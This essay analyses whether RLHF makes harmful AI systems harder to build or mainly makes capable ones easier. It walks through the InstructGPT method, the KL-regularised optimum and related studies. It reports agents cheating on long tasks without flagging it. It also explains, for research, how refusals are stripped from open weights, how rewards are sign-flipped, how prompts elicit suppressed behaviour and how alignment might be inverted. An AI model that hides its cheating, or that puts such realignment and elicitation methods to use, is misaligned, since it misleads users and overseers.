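# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make unaligned AI systems harder to build, or capable ones easier?

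## What human-feedback training does, and the two claims about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Companies use it, along with related methods, to turn a model that continues text into a chat assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses certain requests. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

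Researchers disagree about what the training achieves. Some hold that a model's restraint carries over into whatever is built on it, which makes harmful systems harder to build. Others hold that the training mostly makes the model more useful to any builder, and that its value for safety depends on who deploys the model and how. The answer matters more now that many products are built on a few models. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for making capability control a separate goal from alignment, describes the shift from single-purpose systems to "foundation models", general-purpose models on which developers build many applications.

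### The three steps

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", a base model may reply "Paris". It may also continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", which is a good prediction too because the web is full of quizzes, but doesn't help the user.

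*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI closed this gap for its base model GPT-3 in three steps. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT, and the three steps became the standard method.

The first step, called instruction tuning, trains the model on examples. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some of which customers had typed into OpenAI's interface and some of which the contractors had made up. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, using the same prediction objective as before.

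The second step fits a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. Judging is easier than writing, so here the contractors only ranked: between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. To get from pairs to scores the researchers used a statistical model that, as Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, recounts, Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to the gap between their scores *r*:

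$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73: people should prefer A roughly 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3 the figure is about 0.95. Training charges the reward model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response that the contractor actually chose. That comes to 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, and the scores shift to bring the total down. Only gaps count, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. (By coincidence, 73% is also about how often two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other. The reward model learns from judgements on which people themselves split about one time in four.)

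In the third step the instruction-tuned model practises. It receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score from the reward model; a reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process would find odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

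$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π with the subscript is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much drift costs. Say β is 0.1 and the model now produces some response 100 times as readily as before. The penalty is 0.1 × log 100, about 0.46, and a score of 2 counts as only 1.54. In their main models the researchers also mixed some ordinary text prediction back in, because tuning had lowered performance on several public tests. They described that loss as an "alignment tax": the performance or cost that a developer gives up to make a model safer.

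A tuned model, then, is a base model after instruction tuning, RLHF or both.

### Where refusal comes from

The three steps teach a model to refuse only if the developer includes refusals in the training data. In refusal training, the developer adds demonstrations in which the contractor politely declines a harmful request, and rankings that place a refusal above a competent but dangerous answer. The reward model then scores refusals highly on harmful prompts, and the third step makes the model more likely to produce them. Without this data, the same procedure produces a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without declining any on principle.

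InstructGPT was partway to being a helpful-only model. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because doing otherwise would have required design decisions that the researchers left to later work. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. So the paper that made RLHF famous as an alignment method is mostly about instruction-following. People who argue about "RLHF" often mean only one of its two ingredients.

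Developers have also changed who does the judging. With AI feedback, a second model compares the responses, usually against written principles, and the rest of the procedure stays much the same. The principles, rather than the contractors' instructions, then set out what the trained model should refuse. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers is a bigger change because it doesn't use preferences. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives a reward if the answer passes. For Lambert, which method applies depends on whether a right answer exists, as it does for a sum. Developers still need preferences when there isn't one, such as when judging which of two poems is better.

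Training on checked answers has become more important since 2024, with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. This matters to the whole dispute because a test suite rewards working code regardless of its purpose. Lambert thinks that even RLHF practice has drifted from its original aim of matching human preferences towards making models effective. He adds that outsiders can't check how far a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because companies don't disclose that part of the process.

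### Scaffolds and agents

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To book a ticket or run a program it needs a scaffold: the code, prompts, memory and tools around a model that let it act over many steps. Model and scaffold together make an agent. A very simple one, with the job of finding the cheapest Friday train from Leeds to York, could work like this:

1. The program writes a prompt that contains the goal, a list of tools (here, a web search) and a record of everything so far.
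2. The model replies with its next action, for instance a search for Friday fares.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the record.
4. The program returns to the first step, and stops when the model replies that it has finished or when a limit on steps runs out.

On each pass through the loop, the model reads a request and responds usefully, as instruction tuning trained it to do. A base model works poorly in such a loop because it may well continue the record by inventing the search results. Tuning therefore helps anyone who wants a working agent, whatever the agent is for.

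Refusal can enter only at the second step, and the model can react only to the text in front of it. The builder's program composes that text. If the program keeps the overall goal to itself and passes on one innocent-looking request at a time, the model may have nothing to refuse. There is also a mismatch with the original training. In the third step of InstructGPT each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, after which it ended, so no reward depended on what some larger program did with the response afterwards. (Developers have since begun to train models on longer tasks with tools, which narrows the mismatch but doesn't settle what those tasks reward.)

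### The 2023 argument

The best-known short statement of the problem is *“Aligned” foundation models don’t imply aligned systems*, a post by the pseudonymous Max H on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. It was online by 13 April 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks earlier, and programmers were wrapping the model in agent loops such as Auto-GPT.

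Max H's post argues that alignment is a property of agents, or more generally of systems, and that a model is only a mathematical function until somebody uses it. He says an "aligned model" is usually a "type error", a programmers' term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. The most obvious way to use a language model is to sample tokens until it stops, as a plain call to OpenAI's interface does. He grants that RLHF works well enough there, at least for keeping GPT-4 polite. But builders can also add internet access, tools and loops. Of the three ways he lists to improve an Auto-GPT agent, one is to use a better model, and the other two, adding tools and improving the surrounding code and prompts, don't change the model.

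From this he concludes that RLHF and instruction tuning "definitely" make it easier to build powerful systems. He says they might also make aligned systems easy to build and unaligned ones hard, "but this is far from given". He asks whether tuning makes it easier to build an imaginary Order-GPT and harder to build an imaginary Chaos-GPT. A real agent called ChaosGPT, with destruction as its assigned goal, had appeared that same month. He says he isn't sure, partly because no Auto-GPT application seemed to work very well yet.

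The post offers no measurements for either half, and it overreaches in one place. Max H says other writers tacitly assume either that systems with aligned models inside will be aligned too, or that people will build only trivial systems. He calls both versions dramatically falsified. Auto-GPT's existence plainly falsified the second, but it is less clear that the first was false. An agent with a destructive goal is an unaligned system by any definition, but if such agents hardly worked, the evidence available in April 2023 could show very little about whether their models had hindered them.

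The InstructGPT project provides some support for the basic distinction. Early on, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. For example, a toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but is useful as training data for a toxicity detector. The researchers instead used narrower proxies, such as whether an output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A reader can judge these properties from the text alone, which often isn't possible for harm in Max H's sense.

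A commenter on *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems* agreed with the broad point but thought the post leaned too heavily on the then-recent excitement over agent wrappers. The commenter wrote that language models were not goal-seeking at the time, but that developers might later use reinforcement learning to train them towards goals directly, and then the alignment of the model itself would matter again. Max H replied that some researchers had always worried more about agent-like systems, and that if language models alone turned out to be dangerous, more complex systems could still be more so. The commenter's objection has gained force since, because today's training on long, automatically checked tasks looks a good deal like what the commenter described. It puts into the model some of the persistence and planning that a 2023 builder had to supply from outside, so the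 model's own tendencies matter more than they did. This weakens the claim that "aligned model" is a type error, though a footnote in the post already allows for exceptions if a goal-seeking process forms inside a model. It still doesn't follow that a system built on a well-behaved model will behave well.

Another commenter proposed an analogy in which a company acts against its customers even though each employee sincerely tries to serve them. Max H accepted it for this purpose. They then discussed a hypothetical gym chain with a maddening telephone menu for cancelling memberships. In the commenter's account, no one designs such a menu. Managers set targets for call times and cancellations, and staff try small changes and keep the ones that improve the numbers. Max H thought an unscrupulous manager could simply order it. Either process produces the same menu, and a system can likewise go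 bad with or without its builder intending it. Max H's follow-up post, *Paying the corrigibility tax*, discusses a design whose parts may be harmless when used separately but which is more capable, and probably more dangerous, as a whole.

In later comments, Max H quoted an opponent who credited RLHF with turning "ungovernable large language models into helpful and harmless assistants". The opponent also pointed out that developers can train new instruction-following models purely on text from a larger tuned one, which would pass the cleaner content on to the new models. In response, Max H suggested looking for abilities that the base model had, that nobody meant to remove, and that the tuned model lacks. If a model that has learned to refuse sexual content also gets worse at anatomy questions, tuning has removed knowledge rather than instilled a value. He did not know how the test would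 turn out, and he warned against extrapolating from current models to much more capable ones.

### The two claims

An unaligned system here means one that pursues harmful ends, either because its builder intends them or because it doesn't behave as its builder wants. The *constraint claim* is that tuning a model makes it harder to build unaligned systems from it. The *capability claim* is that tuning mainly makes capable systems easier to build, whatever their purpose.

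They sound like rivals. Whether they are depends on what "harder" compares with. Take some invented figures for the days of work that one builder needs to get an agent running:

| Starting point | Benign agent | Harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 |
| Helpful-only model | 10 | 10 |
| Tuned model with refusal training | 10 | 40 |

Building a harmful agent takes 100 days with the base model and 40 with the fully tuned model, which fits the capability claim. Refusal training makes the same agent take four times as long to build as it would with the helpful-only model, which fits the constraint claim. Both claims are true of the same model and the same builder. Max H's question about Order-GPT and Chaos-GPT calls for a third comparison, between the two columns of the bottom row, which also shows a constraint.

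The two claims would conflict only if the number were higher. If the 40 were 200, tuning would have made harmful agents harder to build than with no tuning, and the words "whatever their purpose" would be false for that builder. For a builder with different access to the same model, the number might be 11. A single figure for the effect of tuning would therefore be misleading even if somebody had it, and the evidence has to be assessed separately for each builder.

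### Four builders

A customer of a hosted model exchanges text with a company's servers but can't change the model's parameters, so refusal training has its best chance of preventing misuse here. A matched trial would test this by running the same harmful task in the same scaffold with the tuned model and with a helpful-only version of it. If the customer fails much more often with the tuned model, or needs far more effort, that would support the constraint claim. The claim would be weaker if the customer could finish the task with little extra effort by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. A refusal of one blunt question is almost no evidence either way. The company may also filter traffic and close accounts. Those measures can work very well, but the credit for them belongs to the host rather than to tuning, and a report that a misuse attempt failed on a live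 service usually doesn't show which was responsible.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model without going through a host. Someone with the weights can therefore train the model further to remove its refusals. The constraint claim is stronger if this takes a lot of data, skill or computing power, or if it reliably makes the model less able. If a short, cheap round of training removes the refusals and leaves everything else intact, the builder gets a helpful-only model, with instruction tuning that another developer paid for. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) treats removal as a real threat, and its proposals for keeping powerful AI from malicious actors include limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, suggests that the better developers align a model with their values, the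 easier they may make it for others to realign it with opposing ones. In that case, tuning could make it easier for this builder to produce an unaligned system.

A developer that trains its own model does not have to remove refusals that someone else trained in. It can hire its own contractors and write its own ranking instructions, and the objective in the third step can be used with any scores (its exact solution has the same form for any reward). The constraint claim could still hold if harmful preferences proved harder to train in than benign ones. One essay that Max H quotes in his 2023 post hints at a reason, which is that developers can more easily instil a tendency when their data contain many examples of it, and human writing contains many examples of decent behaviour. But human writing also contains many examples of bad behaviour. Running the procedure with the preferences reversed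 would test the claim directly. If that costs no more and works as well, tuning as a technique does not constrain developers who train their own models. They might still be constrained indirectly if they save money by training on a tuned model's outputs. For malicious developers, *Safeguarding the Safeguards* proposes a different measure, blocking their access to large computing clusters.

The well-meaning builder wants nothing harmful but gets an agent that misbehaves anyway. Refusals hardly matter in this case, because the builder never asks for anything the model should refuse. The outcome depends on whether the honesty and instruction-following that tuning rewards in single responses last through a long task. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives reason to doubt that they do. It reports that AIs quite commonly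 cheat on very difficult tasks in long-running scaffolds and typically don't flag the cheating, often not even to a user who would obviously want to know. These are one practitioner's observations, and they don't show whether the models cheat because of their tuning or in spite of it.

A lower rate of such departures in agents whose models had more or better tuning would support the constraint claim, provided the agents were equally able and the tasks equally long. An equal or higher rate would count against it. Ability is difficult to hold equal. An agent built on a raw base model would mostly break down early, and an agent that can't do the job has few occasions to cheat at it, so a low rate of departures would not be evidence for the claim. Comparing tuned models is more informative, for example one that learned mainly from human preferences and one that learned mainly from automatic checks.

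## What theory says: the same method can serve opposite goals

The exact solution of RLHF's third step takes the same form whatever the reward favours, so the mathematics gives no sign that harmful preferences are harder to train into a model than benign ones. If they were harder, tuning would hold back even a developer that does its own training. But the exact solution also provides the best theoretical argument for the constraint claim, because it quantifies how far tuning can move a model away from a harmful one.

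### The exact solution

Averaged over the model's responses, the logarithm in the third step's drift penalty is a KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same responses it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

In words: for each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, then average over responses drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. (It is a distance only loosely, since swapping P and Q usually changes the answer.)

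Now fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A model's policy π is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

The quickest proof writes down a candidate and shows that nothing beats it. The candidate multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward, then divides by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

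$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_start(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π\*. This best policy gives each output its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

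Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one wanted, one neutral and one harmful. The starting probabilities and rewards are invented, and β is 0.5. The wanted response gets a weight of 0.6 × e² = 4.43, the neutral one 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the harmful one 0.1 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0018. Dividing each weight by their total, 4.735, gives the tuned policy in the table. The last column shows the result with the sign of every reward reversed.

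| Response | Starting probability | Reward | After tuning | After tuning on the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.6 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.014 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −2 | 0.0004 | 0.935 |

Nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two runs except the minus sign.

Real training only approximates the formula. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared their trained policies with the optimum on a task whose reward they knew exactly. After two million practice responses a significant gap remained, and more training largely closed it. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, also gets close to the optimum. It draws N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward possible at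 each KL divergence, assuming an ideal reward model, and reports that best-of-N nearly reaches it on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. So a builder who can't change the weights but has their own scorer can still shift the outputs towards their own preferences, as long as the model sometimes produces the kind of response they want.

### Distance and effort

The case for the constraint claim rests on distances between policies. The harmful policy in the last column is about 1.9 nats from the starting model and about 7.2 from the tuned one. This means a typical response from the harmful policy is about 7 times more likely under that policy than under the starting model, and about 1,360 times more likely than under the tuned model. If distance were a fair guide to effort, tuning would have made the harmful policy far harder to reach, and the capability claim would be wrong for anyone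 who has to start from the tuned model.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how hard a model is to retrain, however, because it compares outputs, while the difficulty depends on how much data, computing and skill it takes to change the parameters that produce them. Adding a filter that replaces each of the starting model's harmful responses with a refusal gives those responses zero probability. The distance from the harmful policy is then infinite, yet deleting the filter restores the original behavior. A small distance can also be hard to close. Two models that behave alike on everyday prompts are close together even if only one of them can prove a certain hard theorem, and training the other to prove it could take months.

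The formula also applies to reversing the tuning. Suppose the second builder starts from the tuned model and trains on the reversed reward with the same β. The exponentials cancel, and the result is exactly the original starting model. If the builder doubles the reversed rewards or halves β, the result is the harmful policy in the table. A factor of two in a setting the builder chooses therefore accounts for all 7.2 nats.

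Training the tuned model to give the harmful response would, however, be slow at first, because reinforcement learning can only reward a response that the model has actually produced. The starting model gives the harmful response once in 10 tries, and the tuned model about once in 2,600. A builder can avoid this wait by training on written demonstrations first, as ordinary tuning does. Only experiments can show how much extra work this takes in practice.

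The other weakness in the argument from distance is that a very unlikely harmful response can still occur. Halving β in the original run would reduce the probability of the harmful response to about one in a million, but no finite reward and no positive β would bring it to zero unless it began there. At a probability of 0.0004, a service that handled a million such prompts a day would still give nearly 400 harmful responses. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. The objective rewards good behaviour on average, which is what most early work measured. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set out the AI company Anthropic's version of the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They acknowledged that they had studied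 average-case behaviour and left the worst case to later work, and they worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface".

### Flipping the sign

In discussing the wider effects of their work, Bai and colleagues wrote that, "at the most naive level", anyone who can optimise a model for harmlessness can "flip the sign" and produce a harmful one.

Their own data show how similar training for harmlessness is to training for harm. The contractors who probed the model for bad behaviour saw two responses at each turn and picked the *more harmful* one, so the developer had to reverse those choices to train for harmlessness. Anyone can reverse the reward model in the same way, without extra comparisons or better annotators, by swapping the winner and the loser in every pair. The best-fitting scores then change sign, and they fit the swapped data exactly as well as the old scores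 fitted the original.

Bai and colleagues also found an unintended effect that resembled a partial reversal. A reward model that they trained mainly on helpfulness picked the more harmful response much more often than chance, presumably because a competent answer to a dangerous question looks more helpful than a refusal. They reported that systems trained only to be helpful became easier to use for harm.

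A complete reversal had already happened by accident. Ziegler and colleagues were training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone when a bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language while optimising it for negative sentiment. Human raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

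This is close to a direct test of whether harmful preferences are harder to train in, and on this evidence they aren't. The bug required no new data or method, and the model learned quickly. The sentiment task also needed only about 5,000 human comparisons for people to prefer the tuned continuations by a wide margin. But the test was narrow. Ziegler and colleagues used a small model with no refusal training to overcome, and it learned to write one kind of offensive text. No sign error is known to have produced an agent that competently pursues a harmful goal over many steps.

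A real assistant's reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so reversing all of it would produce an assistant that is both harmful and useless. A malicious builder wants to keep the helpfulness reward and reverse the harmlessness reward. The formula allows this because it accepts any reward. Anthropic, for example, collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as separate datasets. But the builder needs the two parts separately, and also needs a reward for competent harm. Reversing the harmlessness reward won't provide that if the original raters only compared bad answers with refusals.

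Some harmful uses require no reversal. A government that wants a chatbot to avoid certain subjects can reward avoidance directly, and Bai and colleagues called concern about censorship, fraud and misinformation "very legitimate". For a developer that trains its own models, the mathematics doesn't support the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes unaligned systems harder to build. Any constraint would have to come from something else, such as the cost of data or computing.

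### A theorem about prompts

A customer of a hosted model has only prompts to work with. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that will draw out the behaviour that tuning suppressed.

They first score every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's score is the average score of the sentences it would write. They then assume three things.

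1. The tuned model is a mixture of two text generators, an ill-behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The weight α can be as small as one likes but not zero.
2. The ill-behaved generator is bad whatever comes before. After every possible prompt, its average score is at most some negative number γ.
3. The two generators stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved one, each further sentence carries on average at least *d* nats of evidence about which generator wrote it, however long the text already is. (Wolf and colleagues write β for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the β in the training penalty.)

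Given these, for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. Before any prompt, the odds on the ill-behaved generator are about α to 1. Each sentence typical of that generator multiplies the odds by about eᵈ, because a mixture gives more weight to whichever generator better predicts the text so far. If α is 0.0004 and *d* is 2, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so four sentences bring them to roughly even and six to about 65 to 1.

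Better tuning does constrain the model, because a smaller α requires a longer prompt, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. But the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so cutting α by a factor of 100 adds 4.6/*d* sentences, or about two and a third in the example. Picking the best of *n* responses with a scorer adds (log *n*)/*d* sentences. A fixed opening instruction from the host does more, under some further assumptions, because the required length then grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also do more, since each one becomes part of the text and shifts the odds back toward good behaviour.

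Of the three assumptions, the mixture is the safe one because, as Wolf and colleagues note, anyone can split a distribution into a better part and a worse part. The second and third are the substantive ones. The theorem requires a generator that behaves badly after any prompt. This is much stronger than requiring every harmful sentence to have a nonzero chance, which language models normally satisfy because they give every string of text some probability above zero. A model that produces one harmful sentence in 2,500 and then returns to normal wouldn't meet the theorem's requirement. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, so it is easy to read more broadly than the theorem allows.

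The way developers train chat models is a reason to doubt the third assumption. If the well-behaved generator has learned to model the harmful requests in the refusal data, it could plausibly produce such a request too, so seeing one would hardly shift the odds toward the ill-behaved generator. Wolf and colleagues also treat prompt and response as one stream of text from a single source, whereas a chat model learns to treat the user's words and its own differently.

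The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had tuned with RLHF. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a model, so as a stand-in they trained a copy to show a negative behaviour and used its text to prompt the original. Within a few sentences, the original model's outputs became close to the copy's, at about the rate the theory predicts. Rough fits for the Llama family put α, the weight of the ill-behaved part, below one in 60 million, so even a tiny weight gave little protection. However, the behaviours tested were expressions of disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which developers don't work especially hard to suppress.

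Even if all three assumptions hold, the result covers less than the title suggests. It concerns the model's next sentence, as Wolf and colleagues point out in their appendix, while many serious harms need pages of competent output or a long series of actions. It also leaves out the host's filters and account bans. Worst-case results also generally allow particular systems to do better. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but concedes that similar results on verifying models don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The theorem makes it implausible that tuning alone could be an absolute barrier for a customer, but it doesn't show how much effort it takes to get past the barrier. If that takes more effort than most customers will make, the constraint claim still holds.

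### The alignment paradox

Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement on the base version of Llama, where *d* was about five times smaller than for the tuned version. They conjectured, without settling the question, that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also more sharply distinct. The second effect shortens the prompt, according to the formula.

Robert West and Roland Aydin build on this idea in *The AI Alignment Paradox* to make a general argument that better alignment may make a model easier to misalign. Their premise is that a model can't reliably do good without some grasp of what is bad. Alignment training, they say, sharpens that distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned. They argue that someone can then invert the distinction and leave the rest alone, including the model's abilities. The inversion could happen inside the network, through the prompt,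 or with a second model that rewrites the finished answers.

There is decent evidence for the opening premise. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave misaligned answers on a multiple-choice test less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. When instructed to pick the answer a misaligned AI would choose, it did so 99% of the time. So a heavily tuned model can still identify the bad option almost perfectly. The questions were meant to be obvious, though, and naming an answer on request is very different from acting on it. The premise is also true of base models, whose training data includes many descriptions of bad behaviour from the web, so it can't by itself explain why tuning would make matters worse.

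That depends on the amount of sharpening. For prompts, leaving aside smaller terms, the required length is log(1/α) divided by *d*. Tuning increases both, so the paradox holds only if *d* grows by the larger factor. If tuning cuts α from 0.1 to 0.0004 (invented figures again), log(1/α) rises from 2.3 to 7.8, a factor of 3.4. The tuned model is then easier to turn than the base model if *d* rises fivefold, but harder if *d* only doubles. Wolf and colleagues' fivefold estimate came from two behaviours in one model family, with stand-ins for the components, and they give no estimate of how much tuning changed α. West and Aydin cite them as having found theoretical and empirical evidence of the dilemma, which is a stronger claim than Wolf and colleagues' own "open conjecture".

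If the network's internal states that lead to good and bad answers differ by roughly the same offset on every prompt, then adding or subtracting that offset switches the behaviour. West and Aydin expect stronger alignment to separate the two groups of states more cleanly, which would make the offset more accurate. Cleaner separation may also put the states further apart, but that only requires a larger shift, much as the doubled reward covered 7.2 nats. West and Aydin only sketch the two cases and do not compare strongly and weakly aligned versions of the same model. They call the piece an opinion article and ask others to formalise the idea and study it systematically.

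Rewriting finished answers is the most practical version, and it hardly depends on the paradox. West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot, so it forwards its citizens' questions to a good foreign one and edits the values in the replies. This would work with any capable model whose answers are mostly useful, whether or not tuning had improved how well it distinguishes good from bad. West and Aydin do argue that a better-aligned model makes the editor easier to build. But most of the benefit to the state comes from the model's competence, so the example supports the capability claim better than it supports the paradox.

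Whether alignment makes a harmful system easier to build also depends on the starting point. A weakly aligned model may be hard to invert cleanly, but it already misbehaves more often, so there is less to invert. A malicious builder cares about the total effort needed to produce a capable harmful system. Testing whether alignment reduces that effort would require aligning copies of one base model to several different degrees, applying the same reversal to each, and comparing the effort involved and the capability of the resulting systems.

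## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows what a builder gains by starting from the tuned version. There are several kinds of gain, and they aren't equally useful to everyone.

Tuning sometimes gives a model a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a copy trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The copy solved clearly more problems, however many attempts each model was allowed.

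In other cases the base model already had the ability and tuning only made it easier to reach. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, also in French, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. They noted that GPT-3 can do tasks like this too but needs more careful prompting.

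Sometimes tuning only produces output that people like better. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately and went through some possibilities. A more direct answer would have been that the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged so much partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility.

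An agreeable manner helps sell a chatbot, but it is of little use to a builder whose program reads the output only for the next command. New abilities and easier access are useful to any builder, including one with harmful aims.

### Why people preferred a much smaller model

In the best-known InstructGPT result, contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time.

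Some of that gap came from prompting. A base model is at a disadvantage when it receives a bare instruction, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. Against this version of GPT-3, InstructGPT's share fell from 85% to 71%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, those shares correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so by that measure the prefix closed nearly half the gap.

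The researchers also checked whether their test favoured InstructGPT. Their prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They also hired new contractors who had produced none of the training data. Neither change made much difference. The preference wasn't purely a matter of taste, because InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

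The tests for toxic language are more relevant to the two claims. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed the user's instructions even when doing so could lead to harm, and that following instructions better also made the models easier to misuse. These results are good evidence for the capability claim, at least for a tuned model with hardly any refusal training.

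### An exam average that barely moved

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, so tuning seemed to make almost no difference.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score for AP Microeconomics, an American school exam, fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. In all, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. Much of this is probably noise, because the exams have few questions. On the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics competition, the rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers.

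OpenAI's prompts looked like answer keys. The example it published has five solved problems, each with an explanation and a letter answer, followed by the new question. A base model is good at continuing a document like that, so it didn't need tuning to understand what to do. OpenAI left the essay and other free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that can follow instructions.

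The exams removed the advantage of easier access, and their multiple-choice answers left no room for style. They therefore mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, and tuning had added almost nothing to either. The InstructGPT study had measured nearly the opposite. Its prompts were real customer requests, of which about 57% asked the model to write something or brainstorm, and only about 18% were classification or question-answering. Success on requests like those depends mostly on doing what the customer asked. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right.

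*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) provides a more direct check on the same family of models as the preference result. It tests whether a model can follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence, a task where success is easy to verify. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 38.5% right, and InstructGPT at the same size got 35.6%. The standard error on each figure is 1.3 points, so the difference may not be real. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters got 2.5%. Raters had preferred a tuned model of that size to the full GPT-3, but a builder who switched for that reason would have lost nearly all of the performance on this task.

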